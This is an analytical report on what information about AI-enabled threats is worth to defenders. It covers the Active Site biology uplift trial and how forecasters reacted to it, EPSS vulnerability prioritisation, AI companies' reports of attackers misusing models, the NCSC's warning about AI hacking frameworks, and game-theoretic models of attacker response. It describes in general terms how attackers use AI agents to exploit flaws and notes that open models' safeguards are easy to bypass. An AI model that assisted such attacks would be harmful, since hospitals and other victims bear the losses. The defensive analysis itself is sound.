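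Diffusion forecasts have been right about the direction of change, and the 80–90% probability the NCSC gives such judgements looks reasonable. There is much less evidence on whether they get dates right. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027, which will be one of the first clear tests. Its estimated lag of four to six months from the newest model's release in November 2026 would put this as early as spring 2027. An organisation that needs six months to replace its old systems should plan for spring, because being ready too early would do it much less harm than being ready too late.

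Forecasts of harm need the widest margins. For common crimes such as ransomware, a tenfold range is sensible, from about a third of the estimate to three times it. This is because experts and a language model differed by a factor of ten or more in some of Murray and colleagues' estimates of how much AI increases losses. For rare catastrophes, the gap between the tournament's two groups suggests a hundredfold range, from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it.

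Such a wide range can still support a decision. In the biological-risk study, experts estimated that safeguards and DNA screening would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If they were right, the measures would save at least 850 lives in an average year; if they overestimated the benefit tenfold, the figure would be 85. A government that would pay for these measures to save 85 lives a year does not need a better forecast, but one that would pay only to save several hundred has good reason to find out first whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory.

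## How much did one laboratory trial change estimates of biological risk?

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran an uplift trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI models help beginners in a biology laboratory. Few other questions about AI-enabled threats have been tested directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to estimate biological risk before and after they learned the trial's result. Together, the trial and the forecasts are probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the value of information about an AI threat, because we know the trial's cost, its result and how much it changed the forecasters' estimates.

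### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet on computers that blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions.

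The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was how many participants completed three core tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI models (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

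The secondary outcomes were more favourable to the models. On the easiest core task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap on this task just missed statistical significance across all participants and reached it among those who attended nearly every session, but a team that compares several tasks in two sets of participants will sometimes find a significant gap by chance. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. In an analysis they designed after the main one, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models lower the chance of success, to 2.62.

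### What the result rules out

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than they expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

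If models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. But the data are strong evidence against larger effects. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would finish. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer finishers among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

The trial's conditions could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a laboratory and all their materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But they had only 156 hours and could not study at home, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image to one. Someone with a year might learn to use the models better. Heavier use alone would probably not be enough, since participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at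 the easiest task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### How forecasters reacted

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. The table shows their median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
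|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and virologists' the least, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be partly due to chance. The virologists overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, so a large part of their error came from misjudging the beginners rather than the models. They may have forgotten how long it took them to learn the skills.

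Forecasters made the opposite error about AI benchmarks, where models did better than the median forecaster expected. A planner who adjusted every AI forecast towards faster progress would therefore have made these laboratory forecasts less accurate. Planners need a separate record of how accurately forecasters predict the help models give people in a laboratory, and so far that record covers very few trials.

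Survey respondents also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, the same as in the institute's 2025 expert study, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small change may not be entirely due to the trial, because the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates and followed three months of other news.

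The surprising result may have moved the risk estimate so little because much of the risk does not depend on what beginners can do with AI. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, had various results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the group with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These figures lie close to a straight line, on which every ten percentage points of success add about 0.2 percentage points of risk. Extending the line to zero success leaves a risk of about 0.2%. This rough extrapolation suggests that two thirds of the current risk would come from other sources, such as laboratory accidents and trained attackers, which no trial of beginners could rule out.

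### What the trial was worth

Suppose a government is considering a defence programme for 2028. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- A large outbreak would cost exactly $1 trillion.
- The programme would halve the probability of one, whatever its cause.
- The programme has no other benefits, and its whole cost counts against that one year.
- The government adopts the median forecast as its own and cares only about the average outcome.

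If p is the probability of an outbreak, the programme averts an expected loss of 0.5 × p × $1 trillion. The table shows this amount minus the cost of each of two possible programmes.

| Probability of an outbreak | Expected loss averted | Net gain from a $1 billion programme | Net gain from a $2.5 billion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (after the trial) | $1 billion | 0 | −$1.5 billion |
| 0.3% (before the trial) | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | −$1 billion |
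| 0.7% (if 25% succeed in a repeat) | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 1.3% (if 50% succeed in a repeat) | $6.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $4 billion |

The $1 billion programme is worth buying at the pre-trial estimate of 0.3% and breaks even at the post-trial estimate of 0.2%. A government unaware of the trial would have bought it and lost nothing on average, so the trial result had no value for this decision. The result would have mattered for a programme costing between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. A $1.25 billion programme, for example, looks worth buying before the trial but loses $250 million on average after it.

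The government's choice of which forecasters to trust matters more to the decision on the $1 billion programme. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately put the risk at 0.18% beforehand and 0.10% afterwards. A government that trusted them would have turned the programme down both before and after the trial.

The $2.5 billion programme is worth buying only if the risk is above 0.5%, so nobody should buy it at 0.3%. A repeat of the trial could change that. Suppose there is a 5% chance that 25% of the group with models succeed, which would raise the risk to 0.7%, and that every other result leaves the risk below 0.5%. The repeat's expected value of sample information (EVSI) is then:

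0.05 × ($3.5 billion − $2.5 billion) = $50 million

The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), which employs one of the trial's senior authors. At that price, a repeat would be worth about 26 times its cost. The 5% chance of a 25% result is an assumption, but the repeat would pay for itself at any chance above 0.19%, or about one in 500. A 25% result would be a surprise. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the group with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

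A more serious weakness in the calculation is the assumption that a result of 25% in a repeat trial would raise the estimated risk of an outbreak to 0.7%. Before the first trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with models to succeed and still put the risk at only 0.3%. A jump from 5% to 25% within a year might justify the higher estimate, because it would show that AI was improving very quickly. But if the result only returned the risk to its original 0.3%, the government would still turn down the $2.5 billion programme, and the repeat would be worth nothing for this decision.

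The $50 million value of repeating the trial also depends on the programme being fairly close to the threshold at which it is worth buying. If the true risks were all ten times lower, even a result of 25% would not justify the programme. If they were all ten times higher, the government should buy it without waiting for the repeat. The repeat would have no value in either case. The survey's definition also does not imply a $1 trillion loss, since an outbreak that killed 100,000 people could do much more or much less economic damage.

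Broad hardening also changes the answer. If the $2.5 billion paid for cleaner indoor air that also prevented $1.5 billion worth of ordinary winter illness, the net cost would be $1 billion. The programme would then be worth buying whether the estimated risk was 0.3% or 0.7%, so repeating the trial could not improve the decision.

### Uplift studies since the trial

Not all the 2026 studies agree with the trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on computer-based biology problems, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Its samples were small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds on the written questions and 47 with scientific training on the programming tasks, but the effect was far larger than any in the laboratory trial. Models can evidently give a beginner correct answers much more easily than they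 can give practical skill.

Anthropic has run its own studies of written plans. In one, described in April in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and safety, biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol. Anthropic found that the 12 who used the model did significantly better than six who had only the internet. Their protocols averaged 4.3 errors serious enough to guarantee failure, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. People who used the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged only 5.6, but they had an extra day to finish. The groups were too small for fine comparisons between models.

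The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June, described five teams of non-experts who planned hypothetical attacks. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but Anthropic found critical gaps in every plan. In a defensive exercise about a crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included specialists. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. None of these exercises included laboratory work, and the defensive ones had no comparison group without AI.

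Experts in the September tests gave the model's biological help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and applied its safeguards as if the model could. Another inconclusive trial of beginners would probably have had little value for that decision.

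The best evidence about what a repeat of the trial might find comes from the original participants' records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One core task began with choices that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having passed the first of these, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task. Bad advice therefore caused part of the failure that had looked like a lack of practical skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

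Better advice could have raised the number of people who completed the task from 12 to about 25, if all 60 who got as far as requesting materials had made workable choices and 41% of them had succeeded. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Doubling success on this one task would roughly double the main result, completion of all three tasks, to about 10%. That is above the forecasters' 7% for 2026, but below the roughly 15% at which the $2.5 billion programme would become worth buying, based on the straight line from the survey.

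A larger rise would require beginners to get better at the practical work too. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that practical skill is less of an obstacle than many people assume. They say a beginner can learn basic manual skills in weeks, while the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, and they think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the participants without AI completed the easiest core task within eight weeks, but very few completed all three.

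The results of a repeat trial would also have to arrive in time to act on. The first trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests in between, and advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. This approach works for models whose developers can tighten the safeguards later, but not for open-weight models. The government with the $2.5 billion programme faces a similar constraint. If the programme takes a year to build, trial results from mid-2027 would come too late for it to protect anyone at the start of 2028.

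## What is intelligence about current attackers worth to defenders?

In cyber security, researchers can compare thousands of predictions with what attackers went on to do, because attacks provide new evidence every day, whereas a laboratory trial takes a year or more to produce one result. The best measurements come from vulnerability management, the work of finding and fixing flaws in an organisation's software.

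Defenders know of far more flaws than they can fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which found that the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. Most flaws do no harm, because attackers never use them. Between mid-2016 and the end of 2022, sensors around the world detected attempts to exploit only 6.4% of all published flaws.

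The backlog has grown since AI models became good at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,004 flaws published in October 2026, four times as many as in October 2025. About 8,500 were rated high or critical, twice the total for all severities a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from reporting practices, which vary a lot between organisations.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

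Many organisations choose which software flaws to fix by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage could follow, but it doesn't estimate whether anyone will try. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a free statistical model that estimates each day, for every published flaw, the probability that someone will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. The version that Jacobs and colleagues describe uses 1,477 inputs, including whether attack code is public, who makes the software and how often people mention the flaw on Twitter.

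They judge a method of choosing flaws by two measures:

Coverage = exploited flaws that the defender fixes / all exploited flaws

Efficiency = exploited flaws that the defender fixes / all flaws that the defender fixes

If attackers exploit 100 flaws and a company fixes 50, including 40 of those 100, its coverage is 40% and its efficiency is 80%. A company that fixed every flaw would have perfect coverage but very low efficiency.

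Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from March 2025, compares the two systems at about the same coverage.

| Method | Share of all flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 unpatched flaws that resemble the published ones, and can fix 60 this month. By these figures, attackers somewhere will try to exploit about 38 of the 1,000. If the group picks the 60 flaws with the highest EPSS scores, it will fix about 28 of those 38. If it picks 60 at random from the flaws with a severity of 7 or above, it will fix about four. The scores are free to download, so they are very good value.

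Prediction has an advantage over severity ratings because repair staff are scarce. A group that could fix half its flaws every month would get the same coverage from either method, and one that could fix all its flaws at once would not need to rank them. Automatic updates and other broad hardening measures that reduce the work of patching therefore make prediction less valuable.

Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025. The announcement includes no new coverage or efficiency figures.

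### A harder test

Empirical Security develops EPSS, and its comparison includes old flaws that attackers have used for years. Exploitation of these flaws is easy to predict and common. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested both systems on new flaws. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, leaving out flaws that were already in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). They then took the 5% of flaws each system ranked highest and counted how many entered the catalogue in the next 180 days.

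| Flaws published | Entered the catalogue later | Caught by EPSS | Caught by severity | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40, so EPSS was about eight times better than chance in 2025, though it still missed most of them. The 2026 numbers are too small to show that EPSS has become worse. They also depend on the arbitrary order of tied flaws. More than 1,400 flaws had a severity of 9.8, and with a different order, ranking by severity could have caught anywhere from one to five.

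Using both systems together adds little. In 2025, the two lists combined had 3,570 different flaws and caught 19 of the 40. Going down the EPSS list alone to 3,837 flaws would have caught 20.

EPSS scores can also rise late. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) studied 22 flaws that entered the KEV catalogue and found that the median score moved 121 times as much after the listing as before it. The sample is small, Netzer's company sells a competing product, and part of the jump is by design because the catalogue is one of the model's inputs. But the criticism fits the misses that Martinuz and Ceravolo found. The security blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) gives the example of MongoBleed, which attackers were exploiting while its EPSS score was close to zero.

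EPSS describes the whole internet. Michael Roytman, who helped develop it, writes for O'Reilly that the model cannot account for which of an organisation's systems hold important data or sit behind other protection. Jacobs and colleagues add that its sensors mostly monitor ordinary internet-facing systems and are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. A hospital or a water company would therefore have to use its own knowledge to adjust the scores.

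### What buyers get from threat-intelligence feeds

Many organisations also pay for feeds, which are lists of internet addresses, file fingerprints and other signs of known attackers. Security software can block these or search for them. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading commercial suppliers and found that they had almost no overlap with each other or with four large free feeds. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers tracked, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When an entry did appear in both suppliers' feeds, it appeared in one an average of a month later than in the other.

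If both suppliers sampled independently from the same pool of attacker activity, an overlap that low would mean each saw only about 3% of it. They probably watch different customers and regions, so their real coverage may be better. Either way, finding no matches in a search against one feed is very weak evidence that a network is safe.

The 14 security professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed were not very worried about poor coverage. They cared mostly about saving their analysts' time, and they judged suppliers informally. Buying this way makes sense for an organisation that uses a feed to decide what scarce staff should look at first, but it gives little reason to expect the feed to stop attacks.

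These figures are six years old and suppliers may have improved, but AI is making part of their job harder. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that analysts increasingly see hackers build new software for each target. When they do, a file fingerprint from one victim is of little use to the next.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and got into a few of them, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and notified victims and the authorities.

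OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. Google's *AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malicious programs that call a language model while they run, for example to rewrite their own code, though some were still experiments. Google has since reported an exploit that attackers built with AI for a flaw nobody had yet patched, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

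An organisation can act at once if Anthropic tells it that somebody has broken into its network. Other organisations get a description of the attackers' methods, with fewer details they can search for. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic's espionage report because it contained no network addresses or file fingerprints. Most of the methods are familiar, so readers who take the reports seriously will usually respond with hardening they already knew they needed.

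The companies also see only their own customers, so no AI company can notice an attack that runs on a downloaded model. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference in November 2026 that many groups use older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one attack that Loui described, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

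### The rise in attacks since September

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), by Britain's NCSC, describes the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model run ordinary hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step. Martin reports that, according to the agency, the frameworks give a typical attacker no new capability. They are just quicker, cheaper and more thorough than a person.

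*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists the weaknesses that the attackers exploit, including passwords that staff left in stored code, unchanged default passwords, services with no login, and mistakes in server settings. Many of these are an organisation's own errors rather than flaws in a published product, so they have no entry in the public list of flaws. EPSS therefore cannot score them and could not have warned the victims, however accurate its scores were.

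The agency said ordinary good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. It recommended fixing known weaknesses, correcting settings (especially those that control who has access) and limiting how many requests an account can make. It also advised defenders to watch for rapid retries, because the frameworks are noisy and fairly easy to detect. Future frameworks built for stealth may be harder to detect.

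The statement is therefore of very little help to a defender deciding what to build, but it does help in deciding how soon to build it. Suppose a hospital group plans to fix its leaked passwords and exposed services over 12 months, but could finish in three for an extra £100,000. If these weaknesses cost it an average of £8,000 a month in expected losses, finishing nine months early saves £72,000, which is less than the extra cost. If attacks have tripled, finishing early saves £216,000. A reliable report of the increase is then worth £116,000 to the group, even though the group does the same work on either schedule.

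The report might be worth even more to a group that relies on outside help, because the group may not find any if it waits for an attack before looking. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some firms no longer have the capacity to take on everyone who asks, though not all firms agree that there is a problem.

### When intelligence stops an attacker

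Some intelligence can help victims recover their files, as well as helping defenders decide when to act. In July 2022 the FBI got into the computer network of Hive, a ransomware gang whose victims included hospitals. Over about six months it copied the gang's decryption keys and gave them to more than 300 victims who were under attack and more than 1,000 earlier ones. The US Department of Justice said in January 2023, when police seized the gang's servers, that this had spared victims $130 million in ransom demands. Some victims would never have paid, so the true saving was probably smaller, but it was still large. The keys could also unlock files the gang had already encrypted, which advice on patching could not do.

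Anthropic's espionage case is similar. The FBI and Anthropic each knew about one particular attacker and controlled something that the attacker needed. The FBI had the keys, and Anthropic could close the accounts.

Such a point of control is much harder to find in the attacks that the NCSC describes. The best-known framework is Artex, but the agency named five others and said that tools come and go, so an attacker who loses one can switch to another. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Police could still arrest the attackers or seize their servers, and a few groups may be behind many of the attacks, in which case intelligence about them would be very valuable. Most of that value depends on the police being able to use it, so a hospital, which can't seize a server, should pay much less than a police force would for a report on who the attackers are.

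### Can prediction keep up with faster attacks?

Prediction helps only if the defender can install the fix before the attack. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, found that the average time between a patch's release and exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) warned American water companies in April that AI had cut the time between finding a flaw and having a working attack to hours.

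Martinuz and Ceravolo's paper shows how little time defenders have to act on a newly published flaw. Of 130 flaws from 2025 that entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue within about six months of publication, 70 were listed within a week. In early 2026 the figure was 27 of 43. A team that picked the top 5% of flaws by Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score on day 7 would have caught 23 of the 130 flaws from 2025 (18%) before they were listed. On day 30 it would have caught only 16 (12%). Defenders have even less time than these figures suggest, because exploitation starts before a flaw is listed.

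Security leaders disagree about whether EPSS is still useful. In April 2026, Anthropic advised fixing everything in the KEV catalogue first and using EPSS to prioritise the rest. Others think that EPSS relies on old data and is already obsolete, according to daily.dev's summary of a CSO Online article.

The critics are probably right about new flaws in internet-facing systems. If attacks start within days, installing every fix on those systems immediately makes more sense than waiting for a score. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that US officials were considering a similar change in May, which would cut the deadline for federal agencies to fix critical flaws from two weeks to three days.

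But the critics' argument is much weaker for the rest of the backlog. A listing means somebody has been attacked, and most organisations with the same flaw still have time to fix it. Patching everything immediately can also disrupt services. Johnson notes that American policymakers are worried about recent outages, which seem to result partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI found. A hospital that must take a system offline to update it will still want to know which updates can wait.

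AI could also make prediction less useful by letting attackers exploit a larger share of flaws. In the 2025 comparison, attackers used about 4% of flaws in a month, so a perfect prediction could make each repair up to 25 times as useful as one picked at random. If cheap AI agents let attackers exploit half of all flaws, a perfect prediction could make each repair at most twice as useful, and nearly all the benefit would have to come from fixing more flaws. The NCSC's account doesn't suggest this has happened yet, since attackers still succeed using forgotten passwords.

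## How does an adversary's reaction change the value of knowing?

An attacker can change plans in response to defences, a possibility the calculations so far have left out. A ransomware gang that finds one hospital well protected may attack another instead. A forecast of the gang's target can then be worth much less than its accuracy suggests, and a ministry that acts on it carelessly can make things worse.

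### Two hospitals and one budget

Suppose a gang will attack one of a ministry's two hospitals, and a successful attack on either would cost the ministry 100 units. The gang would gain 10 units from success at the hospital it prefers and 5 at the other. The ministry thinks each hospital is equally likely to be the preferred one. The chance that an attack succeeds depends on x, the share of the security budget that the ministry spends on the hospital:

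Chance of success = 0.8 × 4⁻ˣ

This is 80% with no protection, 40% with half the budget and 20% with the full budget. Without more information, the ministry should split the budget equally and expect to lose 40 units. If a reliable report named the preferred hospital, the ministry could spend the full budget there and expect to lose 20 units, so the report seems to be worth 20 units.

That is correct only if the gang attacks its preferred hospital even when it is protected. A gang that can see the protection will expect to gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 units there and 0.8 × 5 = 4 units at the unprotected hospital, so it will attack the unprotected one. The ministry will then lose 80 units on average, twice as much as if it had ignored the report.

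A better plan is to spend three quarters of the budget on the gang's preferred hospital. Attacks would then succeed 28.3% of the time there and 56.6% of the time at the other, so the gang would expect to gain 2.83 units from either. If the ministry spends just under three quarters, the gang will still attack its preferred hospital and the ministry will lose about 28.3 units. The report is now worth 11.7 units. The plan follows the rule in Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) that the defender does best by making the attacker's most profitable option as unprofitable as possible.

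### Showing or hiding the defences

If the gang can't see the protection and doesn't know about the report, the ministry can spend everything on the gang's preferred hospital and gain the full 20 units. But if the gang finds out that the ministry has the report, it will expect strong protection at its first choice, and the ministry will anticipate this. In equilibrium, the ministry spends three quarters of the budget on the preferred hospital and the gang attacks the other one a third of the time. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own plan.

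| What the gang knows | Ministry's expected loss with the report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the report or the protection | 20 | 20 |
| It can see the protection | 28.3 | 11.7 |
| It knows about the report but cannot see the protection | 37.7 | 2.3 |

Once the gang knows about the report, the ministry does better by showing its protection than by hiding it, because visible protection influences where the gang goes. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, prove more generally that a defender who spends first and advertises it does at least as well as one who keeps it secret, as long as the attacker has a single best response. This is because a defender who advertises can always choose the spending it would have chosen in secret, and may find something better.

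The rule has exceptions. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) notes that a government can't put a fraction of an air marshal on every flight, so marshals deter more hijackers if nobody knows which flights they are on. Strong protection may also show an attacker which computers hold valuable data, and some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge.

Visible spending can also expose a weakness. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who knows which of its sites are weak and an attacker who does not. Extra spending on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there but makes an attack more likely. If weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, the defender should generally spend as if it did not know which were weak. An audit of weak points would then not change visible spending, though it could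 still guide repairs that outsiders can't see. Secrecy helps less if attackers can use cheap AI agents to test every site themselves.

### Attackers who try harder or give up

Attackers can respond to a stronger defence by increasing their effort as well as by switching targets. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a highly motivated attacker raises its effort from about 6 units to 12.5 when the defender raises spending from zero to 11.5. By their formula, the probability of damage falls from 8.6% to 5%. A planner who assumed that effort would stay constant would have expected it to fall to 3.3%. If the defender spends still more, the attacker reduces its effort, and it gives up when spending reaches 49 units.

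Deterrence can make a forecast worth more than the standard calculation gives. Suppose each attack costs the gang 3 units. If the ministry knows from the report which hospital the gang prefers, it can spend three quarters of its budget there. The gang can then expect to gain only 2.83 from attacking either hospital, which is less than the attack costs, so it attacks neither. Without the report, the ministry has to guess which hospital the gang prefers. Its best plan is to spend about 71% of the budget on one hospital, for an expected loss of about 27. The report is therefore worth about 27 units, compared with 20 against a gang that never reacts. Cheap AI agents weaken this deterrence by making attacks less expensive.

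### When there are many targets

A government has far more than two sites to protect. Bier finds that as the number of similar targets grows, a central defender should eventually stop hardening them one by one, because the chance of an attack on any one site becomes too small to justify the cost. The defender should instead concentrate on a few especially attractive targets or make attacks more difficult everywhere.

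Zhuang and Bier likewise find that as the number of targets grows, hardening each one against attack becomes less worthwhile, while all-hazards measures and protection against natural disasters become relatively more attractive. In one example with a single target, the defender spends only on protection from terrorism. When they add a second target that the attacker values more, the defender protects the first from natural disaster instead. They do not extend this criticism of hardening to intelligence and border security. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, treats such measures as a separate option because, when they succeed, they protect every site at once.

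Broad hardening often has the same advantage. If the ministry required multi-factor authentication at every hospital, a gang that relied on stolen passwords would gain little by moving from one hospital to another, though it might switch to targets in another country.

A single hospital has different incentives from the ministry. If its defences divert the gang to a neighbour, the hospital benefits and the neighbour bears the loss, so a forecast of the gang's target can be worth more to the hospital than to the country. Bier shows that separate owners can spend too much in total because some of their spending only moves attacks around. They tend to spend too little on security that also protects others.

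### How knowing more can leave a player worse off

Free information never harms an ideal planner acting alone, but in a game, other players may behave differently because of what they think the planner knows.

Suppose a hospital group's backups have a 70% chance of working, and the group has no time to repair them before a possible attack. A gang could lock the group's files and demand a ransom of 40 units, with a deadline too short for the group to try restoring the files first. Refusing would cost the group 10 units if the backups work and 60 if they don't, an average of 25, so a group that doesn't know whether they work will refuse. The attack would cost the gang 5 units and it expects no ransom, so it doesn't attack.

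Now suppose the group tests its backups and the gang knows this, but not the result. The group would pay if the backups had failed. The gang can therefore expect 0.3 × 40 = 12 units, and it attacks. The test has raised the group's expected loss from zero to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 units. Real hospitals should still test, because they can usually repair faulty backups before anyone attacks.

The harm in this example arises because the gang knows about the test. Otherwise, it would have stayed away. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, shows that a player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves. Such harm can occur when others' beliefs change too. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, prove that it is possible in almost any game unless something restricts how the players' information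 may change. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe games in which the player who knows more about the facts gets the lower payoff because it can be less sure what its rival will do.

A player can also reveal information by using it. *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations* (Ponssard, 1974) describes two firms that launch a product without knowing whether the market is good or bad. The first firm buys a market study and then sets its price. The second firm knows about the study but not its result, and it sees the first firm's price before setting its own. If the first firm always follows the study, its price reveals the result, and the study is worth nothing to the firm. It does better to choose partly at random, setting a low price eight times in 11 in a good market and two times in 11 in a bad one. The study then adds about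 0.55 units to an expected payoff of 3.5. A ministry is in a similar position when its visible spending depends on secret intelligence.

### Publishing a warning

Someone who discovers a dangerous AI capability or an unpatched flaw has to decide whom to tell, since a public warning reaches attackers too. Suppose 1,000 organisations have a flaw for which a fix exists. If nobody announces it, attackers will break into 2% of them this month. An announcement would raise this to 5% of those that have not installed the fix. If 40% install it at once, the announcement raises break-ins from 20 to 30. If 70% do, break-ins fall to 15. The announcement reduces break-ins only if more than 60% install the fix. But if attackers already know about the flaw and would break into 5% anyway, an announcement helps even if only a few organisations install the fix.

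The legal scholar Peter Swire built a model of when to disclose a security flaw and when to hide it. One of its variables is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Hiding a flaw achieves little against an attacker who can try repeatedly and learn each time, as an AI agent often can.

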